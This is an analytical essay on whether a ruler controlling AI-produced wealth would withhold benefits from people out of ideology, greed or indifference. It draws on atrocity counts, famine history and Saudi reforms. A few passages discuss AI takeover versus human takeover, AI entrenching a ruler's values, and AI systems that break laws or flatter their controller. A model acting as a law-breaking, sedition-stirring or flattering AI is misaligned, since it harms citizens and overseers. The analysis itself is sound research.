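On Leader Maynard's account, whether a controller kept killing or depriving people would depend on whether they felt safe. The Khmer Rouge had thoroughly defeated the previous government, yet they spent nearly four years hunting its supporters and a growing number of imagined spies. A ruler's victories don't remove imagined enemies. AI might help if it could show a suspicious ruler that nobody was plotting, and if the ruler believed it. But the same system could also list everyone who might one day become disloyal.

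Some of the ideas he identifies don't depend on fear of what people will do next. A perfectly secure ruler might still think a group guilty of old crimes, or not part of the community. Those beliefs might not lead him to kill anyone, but they would give him a reason to exclude the group when he shared his wealth.

All but one of the 37 genocides and politicides since 1955 that Harff studied took place during or soon after a war, revolution or collapse of government, and she argues that the exception, in Syria, belongs with the rest. If upheaval ended, mass killing would probably become much rarer, whatever rulers believed. But regimes can withhold benefits without such a crisis. Canada kept sending children to residential schools through decades of peace, and the Taliban closed more places of learning to women after the war was over.

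## How often withholding is ideological and how often indifferent

The Taliban's bans and Canada's residential schools show that rulers' beliefs can keep people from a cheap benefit for years, but not how common such rulers are. Althaus and his co-authors counted deaths from mass violence since 1800 and attribute most of them to fanatics. Herd thinks most suffering under dictators came from incompetence, ignorance and greed, which would matter much less for a rich controller with a very capable AI.

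### A count of atrocities since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* covers 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest. The eight include Stalin's and Mao's killings, the Second World War (which they split into three entries), and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah fought China's rulers in the 1850s and 1860s. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

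They use "major driver" to mean one of the few most important causes. They suggest fanaticism was the single most important cause in only some of the eight, such as the Holocaust.

The percentages cover only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The other 39 million (15%) are assigned to neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Even if fanatics had no part in those deaths or in any of the smaller events, they would still account for most (65%) of the 266 million deaths in events of all sizes.

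The result depends much more on a few enormous events, because fanatics caused most of the deaths in the ten deadliest events but probably not in the smaller ones. The ten deadliest killed 181 million people, which leaves 72 million deaths in the other events above 500,000. Two of the ten are not counted as fanatical: the First World War, which killed about 15 to 20 million people, and Leopold's Congo, which killed perhaps 10 million. The other eight killed roughly 151 to 156 million. If all of those deaths count as fanatical, fanatics caused 18 to 23 million of the 72 million deaths outside the top ten, or about 25% to 32%.

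It is also hard to separate the effect of a ruler's beliefs from the effect of his power using these figures. Totalitarian governments caused 60% of the deaths, and nearly 80% of the deaths fanatics caused happened under them. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics create totalitarian states because they need total control to carry out their plans. That seems right about Hitler and Lenin, but it means we can't tell from the count how many people a fanatic with less power would have killed.

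They did the coding themselves, and they say that they aren't historians and remain unsure about many of the labels. Some of their choices make little difference. For example, if they had adjusted death tolls for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

### The famines left out of the count

The count is meant to cover only intended deaths. Althaus and his co-authors include the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the Great Leap Forward famine, which killed about 30 million by their estimate.

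They relax this rule for three older events with poor records: the Taiping Rebellion, the Congo, and the Dungan Revolt in north-western China. For these, they also count deaths from hunger and disease. They think only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese rebellions came from direct violence. Leaving out 10 million of the Taiping deaths would lower the fanatical share only from 69% to about 67%.

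One critic objected that it is circular to select intentional killings and then find that fanatics committed most of them. The reply was that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, as Leopold's men did. This is a good answer, because the count could have shown that most intentional killings had those motives instead.

Putting the excluded famines back changes the result moderately. Another 27 million deaths from India and 30 million from the Great Leap raise the total to 310 million. The fanatical share falls to 56% if the Great Leap was a mistake, but only to 66% if it was a product of Mao's fanaticism. The defence in the same exchange was that the Leap was clearly a product of ideological zeal. Mao's case is hard to classify because he didn't want people to starve, but his doctrine made him ignore the signs that they were starving.

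Althaus and his co-authors concentrate on intended deaths because they think these best reveal what rulers want for its own sake. This is a good reason to study massacres if we want to know how bad the worst controllers could be.

Leaving out famines in which rulers export grain while their subjects starve is harder to justify when the question is how common indifference is. Such a ruler may not want his subjects dead, but he shows how little he would give up to save them, so these famines are much of the best evidence about indifferent rulers. A count of deaths also misses most withholding of other benefits. The Taliban's school ban has cut short the education of roughly two million girls but would add almost nothing to the count.

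### Who counts as a fanatic

Several readers thought the label "fanatical" was too flexible. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist raised the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, during a US-backed purge of communists. The reply attributed these killings largely to fanatical anti-communism. That may be fair, but the Indonesian army was also destroying its main rival for power. If an atrocity counts as fanatical whenever the killers believed strongly in their cause, almost all atrocities will count.

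Another reader suspected a double standard, in which crimes by liberal governments count as betrayals of liberalism while crimes by communist governments count as communism in action. The defence was that liberal states have to hide their crimes from their own courts, press and voters, whereas Marxism-Leninism calls for one party to hold all power. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle what motivated particular officials. A third reader pointed out that British officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about famines. Calling those officials indifferent leaves out their belief in free markets, though that belief doesn't make them fanatics.

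The most basic objection was that large imbalances of power cause atrocities and that beliefs mostly make little difference. One critic said ideology is often like "the little guy riding on top of the elephant", and that the elephant would trample as many people without him. The critic argued that the Mongols built an empire by slaughter without needing to think their enemies evil, and that European colonists would have taken land from weaker peoples whatever they believed. But the critic accepted that some killing, such as Stalin's Great Purge, came from ideology and was useless to the people who ordered it.

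The count attributes every death in a fanatical event to fanatics, even though Germany might have fought another war under a merely nationalist government. So 69% is the share of deaths in which fanatics were involved. The share that would not have happened without fanaticism must be lower, by an unknown amount.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory by people who also care about who belongs to their group. In this model, a ruler can both want his neighbours' land and think they don't deserve it. Using data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion has a stronger link than ethnicity. These associations don't prove that belief caused the killing.

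### Herd's case for incompetence and greed

Herd argues that under dictators, famines from poor management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he says the ratio depends on how one classifies deaths that rulers didn't want but accepted as a side effect. One of his examples is a Soviet official's promise to Khrushchev that the Ryazan region would triple its meat production in a year. The region slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that its output collapsed afterwards. Another is Mao's campaign against sparrows. Peasants killed the sparrows for eating grain, and insects that the birds would have eaten then damaged the crops.

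The ratio of ten to one fits Mao fairly well, since the famine killed far more people than his political campaigns, which probably killed a few million. It doesn't fit Hitler at all. Whether it fits Stalin depends mostly on how the famine of 1932–33 is classified. Althaus and his co-authors count it partly as deliberate killing, while Herd would presumably blame it on bad management. Across all governments the ratio is clearly wrong, because famines have killed somewhat more than 100 million people since 1870, far fewer than mass violence has killed since 1800.

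Herd is right that a controller with honest and very capable AI advisers would be unlikely to wreck a harvest by accident. But Mao and Pol Pot kept themselves ignorant by punishing honest reports, and a controller could tell an AI not to report bad news. Herd thinks rulers would rarely do this because they would remember giving the order. That is plausible for a ruler who merely dislikes criticism, but less so for one who is convinced that critics are enemies of the revolution.

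Leopold II of Belgium is the best example of greed as the motive. He ruled the Congo as his personal property from 1885 to 1908 and made a fortune from wild rubber. His agents gave villages quotas, took women hostage until the men delivered, and killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Collecting rubber left villagers little time to grow food, so many starved. Racism made this easier for Europeans to accept, but Leopold had no doctrine that required the Congolese to suffer. He wanted the money, and spent much of it on palaces and monuments in Belgium.

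The case partly supports Herd. Leopold's agents hurt people because they needed their labour, and a controller whose machines could make rubber would have no reason to take anyone hostage. But Leopold was already a rich king when he started, and he never decided that he had enough. There is also no sign that he would have used spare wealth to help the Congolese. A Leopold with AI would probably leave people alone, but that would do little for those with no work and no land.

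### Grading famines by how much the government meant

Famines resemble the withholding of cheap benefits more than massacres do, and their motives vary more. In *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003), the lawyer David Marcus proposed four grades of government conduct. In the worst, a government deliberately starves people. In the second, it recklessly continues a policy after learning that the policy is causing starvation. In the third, it is indifferent and ignores hunger it could relieve. In the fourth, it tries to help but is too incompetent to do it well. Marcus wanted international law to treat the first two as crimes.

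*Mass Starvation* (2018), by the famine researcher Alex de Waal, uses this scale and lists about 60 famines and episodes of forced starvation since 1870 that each killed at least 100,000 people. Applying the scale to six of the largest gives a rough idea of how the grades compare, though historians would dispute several of the grades assigned.

| Famine | Deaths, millions | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
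| Soviet territory under German attack and occupation, 1941–44 | about 4 | Deliberate |
| Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | 16.5–45 | Reckless |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | 5.5–6.5 | Reckless, partly deliberate |
| Southern India, 1876–78 | over 5 | Indifferent |
| Bengal, 1943 | 2–3 | Indifferent |
| Northern China, 1876–79 | 9.5–13 | Incompetent |

If the Great Leap killed 30 million people, reckless governments caused about 60% of these deaths. Excluding the Great Leap, they caused about a fifth of the remaining deaths. Because one decision by Mao changes the share so much, neither figure is strong evidence about rulers in general. Of the six famines, one was deliberate, two resulted from recklessness, two from indifference and one from incompetence.

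Greater wealth would affect the four grades differently. A rich government can feed people even if it is fairly incompetent, and an indifferent one with any goodwill will do so once food costs it almost nothing. A reckless government starves people because it wants something else more, so the effect of wealth depends on whether that aim still competes with food. Mao wanted steel, for example, and with enough wealth he could have had both steel and food.

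Deliberate starvation often has a strategic purpose and may end once that purpose is achieved. The Nigerian government used hunger to win the civil war of 1967–70. It blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra, and perhaps a million or more people died, mostly of starvation. After Biafra surrendered, the government let food in, although it kept out some of the charities that had helped the rebels. The German planners who expected tens of millions of Soviet civilians to starve also had a practical aim, since they wanted the grain for their own army and people. But they thought of the victims as racially inferior and intended to settle Germans on their land, so victory would have given them no reason to stop.

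De Waal's history suggests that prosperity has already made a larger share of the remaining hunger deliberate, because governments can now prevent hunger much more easily. Famines killed close to a million people a year on average in the century after 1870, and have killed less than a tenth as many a year since 1980. He credits better transport, public health and humanitarian aid, as well as the decline of empires and totalitarian states. War causes most of the famines that still occur, often because armies block food on purpose, as the Rapid Support Forces did when they besieged the Sudanese city of El Fasher in 2024 and 2025.

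### Deaths, regimes, people and years

Fanaticism looks like the main problem or a rare exception depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share that is clearly fanatical |
|---|---|
| Ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 | 8 of 10 |
| Deaths in atrocities that killed over 500,000 | 69% |
| World population under Stalin or Mao in 1950 | about 30% |
| People who hold fanatical views today | 6–12% |
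| Countries today | 3 of about 195 |
| World population under those three governments | about 2% |
| World output under those three governments | 0.5% |

The three countries that Althaus and his co-authors counted in their early 2026 estimate are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. The estimate leaves out the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, because other governments don't recognise them as a state. Althaus and his co-authors also see worrying tendencies in China and Russia, but consider both far from truly fanatical. Including those two countries would sharply raise the totals, to about 21% of people and about a fifth of output.

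The estimate that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views rests mainly on surveys about ideological violence, many of them more than ten years old. It includes about 400 million Muslims, 200 to 250 million Christians, 50 to 400 million extreme nationalists and 5 to 50 million communists, with some overlap. Respondents may feign or hide support for violence, and the total also depends heavily on how strictly one defines fanaticism. Someone who tells a pollster that violence in defence of their religion is sometimes justified may still favour giving unbelievers free medicine.

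Ranking regimes by deaths can also give the opposite order from ranking them by years of deprivation. The Khmer Rouge ruled just under eight million people for less than four years, or fewer than 30 million person-years. North Korea has kept about 25 million people poor and unfree for the last 30 years, or 750 million person-years, which makes it much the larger case for someone worried about withheld benefits. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that its government caused only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, compared with nearly two million in Cambodia, yet nearly half of its people are malnourished.

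Most of the revolutionary leaders Kim studied started no mass killings, though as a group they started far more than their share.

### Whether indifferent controllers are the main case

A country's share of economic output or of AI development is probably the best predictor of who will control AI wealth, because a ruler without advanced AI is unlikely to control it. By that measure, today's clearly fanatical governments carry little weight, and Althaus and his co-authors think they have almost no chance of catching up in AI. The controller is more likely to come from the United States or China, where most leaders would probably be indifferent or mildly kind to most people. So it is reasonable to treat an indifferent controller as the most likely case.

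Other controllers are worth planning for too. Fanatics governed about 30% of humanity as recently as 1950, and with that much power they caused a large share of the worst harm. A person could also seize control of AI without first running a fanatical state.

The 2% figure also leaves out most motives for objecting to someone's having a benefit, because people can object without being fanatics. Neither the city council that closed Jackson's swimming pools nor the American officials who planned to burn usable contraceptives claimed to possess infallible truth or wanted to exterminate anyone. Such objections are much more common than fanaticism, though they usually cover only one benefit or one group, and nobody has counted how many rulers hold them. The people in the punishment survey who supported creating a hell also don't live under clearly fanatical governments.

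Even a perfect count of past motives would understate how much ideology matters once sharing is cheap. In a hypothetical group of 100 poor rulers who all leave people hungry, ninety would like to feed everyone but want the money for something else, and ten think the hungry deserve it. Ideology explains a tenth of the hunger. If food then becomes a hundred times cheaper, the ninety feed their people, and ideology explains all the hunger that is left, though none of the rulers has changed his mind.

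## Whether wealth, security or time softens ideological rulers

A ruler who thinks the hungry deserve to go without food might still change his mind. Herd expects nearly everyone who holds secure power to become kinder over the decades, but Althaus et al. expect fanatics to keep their original beliefs.

### Why secure power might make a ruler kinder

Herd thinks that people's behaviour, and eventually their character, depends heavily on their circumstances, and that struggling for power brings out the worst in them. No ruler so far has been truly safe. Many monarchs knew that if they lost power, their enemies might torture or kill them and their families. This fear leads rulers to strike first and to believe whatever excuses doing so.

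A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nobody to fear, so fear would no longer give him a reason to be cruel. He would also hear the truth more often. Dictators' advisers usually flatter them, but Herd thinks a very capable AI would do so only if asked, and that few rulers would ask. Sooner or later he would ask the AI whether the people calling him a tyrant and a buffoon were at least partly right.

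Herd doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries, and thinks most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. He also thinks few rulers would bind themselves to their early opinions, because doing so would limit their own freedom.

Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people with dark personalities often behave badly because they gain from it, and a world leader who already has everything gains less. But he expects anyone who seizes the whole world to be unusually self-obsessed, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. On balance, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

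### What Herd's critics replied

Herd's opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, thinks that the less power people have, the worse rulers treat them. King Leopold treated the Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congolese. But this comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the Congolese were both weaker than the Belgians and more profitable to abuse.

cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser in the first place. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A ruler with a flattering AI could drift into thinking of other people as less important, or less real. Herd concedes some of this, since leaders do collect flatterers and might tell their AI to join in.

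One reader observed that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might control the culture to stay admired. Herd replied that the most straightforward way to be admired is to give people what they want. Another reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and never has to grow up. Herd replied that the ruler doesn't need to grow, because the average person's existing values would already produce good results. That may be true of the average person, but a ruler with an objecting motive would still have to change.

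A third reader suggested that rulers who thought themselves good would never torture anyone. They would offer "incentives", and if a bad person's life became hell, they would say he had freely chosen it. Herd answered that a well-designed world could use "a gradient of enjoyment toward better behavior", though he wasn't sure anyone should be designing ways to change people. Such a gradient would be pleasant, but it would still make benefits depend on behavior, and a paternalist might keep it forever with a clear conscience.

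### What a ruler does on learning that he is wrong

Herd assumes that a ruler would want to know about his mistakes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics want vindication most of all, and that they try to change facts that contradict their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

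Althaus and his co-authors imagine the leader of a theocracy who gets a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people for his faith. An honest AI would have to tell him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. He may well not want to hear this. If he asked the AI to help him become the person he wished to be, it might make him more devout and more ruthless.

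Both descriptions fit real people, so the disagreement is largely about how many rulers regard their own certainty as a virtue. Althaus and his co-authors cite surveys in which about 20% of people in Western countries didn't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. More than 90% of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Most of these people aren't fanatics, and no doubt they change their minds about many things. Still, a ruler who held some beliefs regardless of the evidence wouldn't be unusual.

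Some objections also don't depend on a factual mistake. An honest adviser can show a ruler that a vaccine isn't poison, but would have much more trouble refuting the view that only God may set the length of a life, or that idle people deserve to be poor. Herd himself says that reflection makes a person's values more coherent, which is very bad if those values were already bad on balance.

A zealot might also welcome the chance to stop reflecting. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a religious zealot could choose to make his faith unshakeable. He might see this as proof of loyalty, though Herd would see it as giving up freedom.

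The economist Bryan Caplan's work challenges Herd's first step, the claim that rulers are cruel because they are afraid. In *The totalitarian threat*, he argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Nobody can measure that fraction, but the Khmer Rouge's confiscation of cooking pots fits his account well. If he is right, making rulers secure would remove the smaller of their two reasons for cruelty.

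The twentieth century's most powerful dictators didn't obviously mellow. Stalin had won a world war and had no open rival when he began a new purge, this time of doctors, in the months before he died. By Caplan's reckoning, Mao passed Stalin as history's leading mass murderer after about twelve years in power, and he started the Cultural Revolution at 72. Herd can fairly reply that neither man was secure in his sense, since both were mortal and had colleagues who might turn on them, but that also means no historical ruler can confirm his theory.

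### Saudi Arabia with and without oil money

It is easier to test whether wealth softens ideological rulers than whether perfect security does. Saudi Arabia has used oil money to pay for free schooling, free health care and many government jobs since the 1970s. Yet it barred women from driving until 2018, and for decades women needed permission from a male guardian, usually a father or husband, to travel abroad, to marry and often to work.

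The money helped to keep these rules in place. In 1979 armed extremists seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, and the frightened monarchy gave conservative clerics more money and authority. For decades, Saudi kings supported scholars and institutions that taught Wahhabism, an austere form of Sunni Islam, according to The Conversation's *Saudi reforms are softening Islam's role*. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, with oil at around $100 a barrel, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of benefits, or roughly $7,000 per citizen, including extra money for the religious police. That same year, women campaigned for the right to drive, and the police arrested some of them.

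The driving ban was expensive as well as unpopular with these women. Families spent more than $3.7 billion in 2016 on foreign men to drive them, according to Saudi media reports cited in *End of Saudi Driving Ban Removes Key Roadblock for Women*, from AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. That is about half a percent of GDP, though some rich families would have kept their drivers anyway.

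The rules then changed quickly. In 2016 the government took away the religious police's power to arrest people, partly to reassure foreign businesses (Carnegie Endowment 2016). In September 2017 King Salman decreed that women could drive, and the ban ended the following June. In August 2019 the government let women get passports without a guardian's approval and register their children's births (Human Rights Watch 2019). Human Rights Watch noted later that month that women over 21 could also travel abroad without permission, but still needed a guardian's consent to marry.

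Many observers thought Saudi Arabia let women drive for economic reasons. The oil price had collapsed in 2014, and Fortune (2017) attributed the decree less to a commitment to women's rights than to "rank economic considerations". About 60% of Saudi citizens were under 30, and foreigners held 7 million of the country's 12 million paid jobs, according to The Conversation's *The real reason Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on women driving*. The government's economic plan, Vision 2030, aimed to raise women's participation in the workforce from 22% to 30%. Participation had reached 37% by 2022.

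But a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. Saudi oil revenue fell by more than four-fifths between 1981 and 1986, and the government kept its ban on women driving. When dozens of women drove through Riyadh in protest in 1990, officials confiscated their passports and made the ban stricter. The restrictions also didn't return when oil passed $100 again in 2022.

The country's leadership had also changed. Salman became king in 2015 and made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince in June 2017, three months before the driving decree. The Washington Institute describes the son, then 32, as the real force behind the decree and as much less socially conservative than his elders. The Christian Science Monitor's *What drove Saudi Arabia to lift driving ban* also suggests that he may have determined the timing. He was willing to confront the clerics too, and the authorities jailed several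 prominent ones that September.

The most likely explanation is that both changes were necessary. Low oil prices gave the government a reason to want women at work, and a new ruler who didn't share the clerics' objections was ready to act on it. Abdullah may not have shared them either, since he told an American interviewer in 2005 that he believed women would drive one day. He probably kept the ban to keep the clerics' support, and oil revenue made its economic cost easy to bear. The clerics' objection was sincere and they didn't drop it as the country grew rich, but they lost when a prince stopped deferring to them.

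The crown prince's growing security hasn't made him generally tolerant. In May 2018, weeks before women could legally drive, the authorities began arresting women who had campaigned for that right. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that some of those who had fought hardest for the new freedoms were still in prison or facing unfair trials. He seems to have objected strongly to women making demands, even for a change he didn't oppose.

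### How other ideological regimes ended

The Khmer Rouge lost power because Vietnam invaded, mainly in response to Khmer Rouge attacks on its border villages. Pol Pot led a guerrilla army for most of the next two decades. In 1997, six months before he died, he told a journalist that his conscience was clear. He was far from secure by then, but he had had many years to reconsider.

In China, Mao's death softened the regime. He abandoned the Great Leap in 1961 but kept the communes and went on launching political campaigns until he died in September 1976. Within a month his colleagues had arrested his widow and her closest allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, was in charge by the end of 1978, and families soon went back to farming their own plots. In Econlib (2005), Caplan compares this with the Soviet Union, whose government killed far fewer of its own people after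 Stalin died. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he argues more generally that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers and that the outlook is bleak until the whole founding generation has died.

North Korea has outlived its founding generation without softening much. Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and Kim Jong-il in 2011 (Carnegie Endowment, 2015), and each time a son took over. Caplan thinks totalitarian states struggle with succession because they can't keep up with freer rivals without exposing future leaders to demoralising ideas from abroad. Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland, yet in 2020 his government introduced long prison sentences for watching South Korean television.

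Taiwan is better evidence for Herd. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had once run the secret police for his father's dictatorship, ended martial law in 1987 after about fifteen years as the country's effective leader. So a ruler can soften in office, but Chiang also faced growing opposition and American pressure, which a ruler with secure control of AI would not face.

*Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have ended. Althaus and his co-authors are more pessimistic about resistance, at least against the worst regimes, because no popular uprising removed Stalin, Mao, the Nazis or the Khmer Rouge. Afghanistan has not been invaded or changed leaders since 2021, and the Taliban have kept all their main bans on women.

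### What AI would change

Saudi women gained partly because the state needed them to work. L Rudolf L and Duvenaud expect governments to have less reason to treat people well once machines do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, points out that even a totalitarian state still needs people to staff its police. The paper credits the need for educated workers with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

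Some writers compare a government that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. The comparison is a good one, but Saudi Arabia's oil income could fall, as it did when prices collapsed in 2014, and the country still needed people to staff its army and civil service. A ruler whose machines did all the work would not face a similar collapse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that rulers have always needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could replace that coalition.

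AI could also end succession. Forethought calls death a natural brake on entrenched values and imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who accepted death could leave an AI to enforce his laws, with stored copies of the original AI to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Or he could design the next generation to agree with him. If the Saudi clerics of 1979 had been able to do any of this, a 32-year-old prince with different views would have made no difference.

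Foreign armies may also be less able to stop such rulers. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Althaus and his co-authors think advanced technology may favour defenders even more.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Governments control people by threatening to punish them, and threats may not work on an autonomous AI system that breaks the law or stirs up sedition. Rulers would also face many more unemployed and aggrieved citizens. This may well describe the early years, but it gives little reason for hope, because a ruler who can't trust his own AI systems still has all the fears that Herd hopes to remove.

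Herd and cousin_it draw different lessons from these dangers. cousin_it wants many people to have their own powerful AI so that they can resist their rulers on a small scale, and he expects defences against home-made weapons to improve along with the weapons. Herd thinks this relies on defenders defeating every weapon anyone ever invents, and he considers one secure ruler less risky.

### An income or a share of the machines

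People could also keep some power by owning part of the capital (the machines, buildings and companies) that produces the wealth. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, compares ways of supporting everyone after AI and robots can do all the work. It ranks them by how much control each gives people over capital.

Philanthropy gives people no control over the benefits they receive. A basic income, in which the government pays everyone cash, gives them very little, because they can protect it only by voting. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, gives them somewhat more, because the state can influence companies as a shareholder and still gets its dividends if they move abroad. With universal basic capital, people hold the shares themselves, so they vote at company meetings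 and receive dividends directly.

An income is the easiest of these to cut off for a ruler who objects to people having it. Officials would only have to strike names off a list, much as Dewdney did with rations, and they could add a condition just as easily. A sovereign wealth fund protects citizens little better if they don't control the state. For example, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Saudi Arabia's fund, one of the largest in the world.

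Shares are safer, but only while courts protect them. In 1938 the Nazi government made Jews register their property, including their shares, and then used the records to take it. Trammell and Ho therefore describe an extreme version in which each citizen owns particular machines, fitted with a "kill switch" that can shut them down or destroy them. People could withdraw their capital as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho accept that this would be very dangerous if badly done, and offer it mainly to show what real control would look like.

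Even kill switches would protect a majority much better than a minority. Suppose everyone has an equal share of the machines and the ruler turns against a group that makes up 1% of the population. If the whole group switches off its machines, output falls by about 1%, a loss the objecting controller in the model might accept to get his way. The group would need many other people to join in, and those people might share the ruler's objection. He might also have an army that could seize the machines first.

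Trammell and Ho think people who argue for owning capital may be too fatalistic about relying on a basic income. Rich countries already support millions of old and disabled people whose work they don't need, and could keep doing so indefinitely. Worried people could also buy shares with part of a basic income, though many might save too little or invest badly. But today's pensioners vote in large numbers, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old themselves. A single ruler who didn't face voters or expect to age would have neither of these reasons to keep paying.
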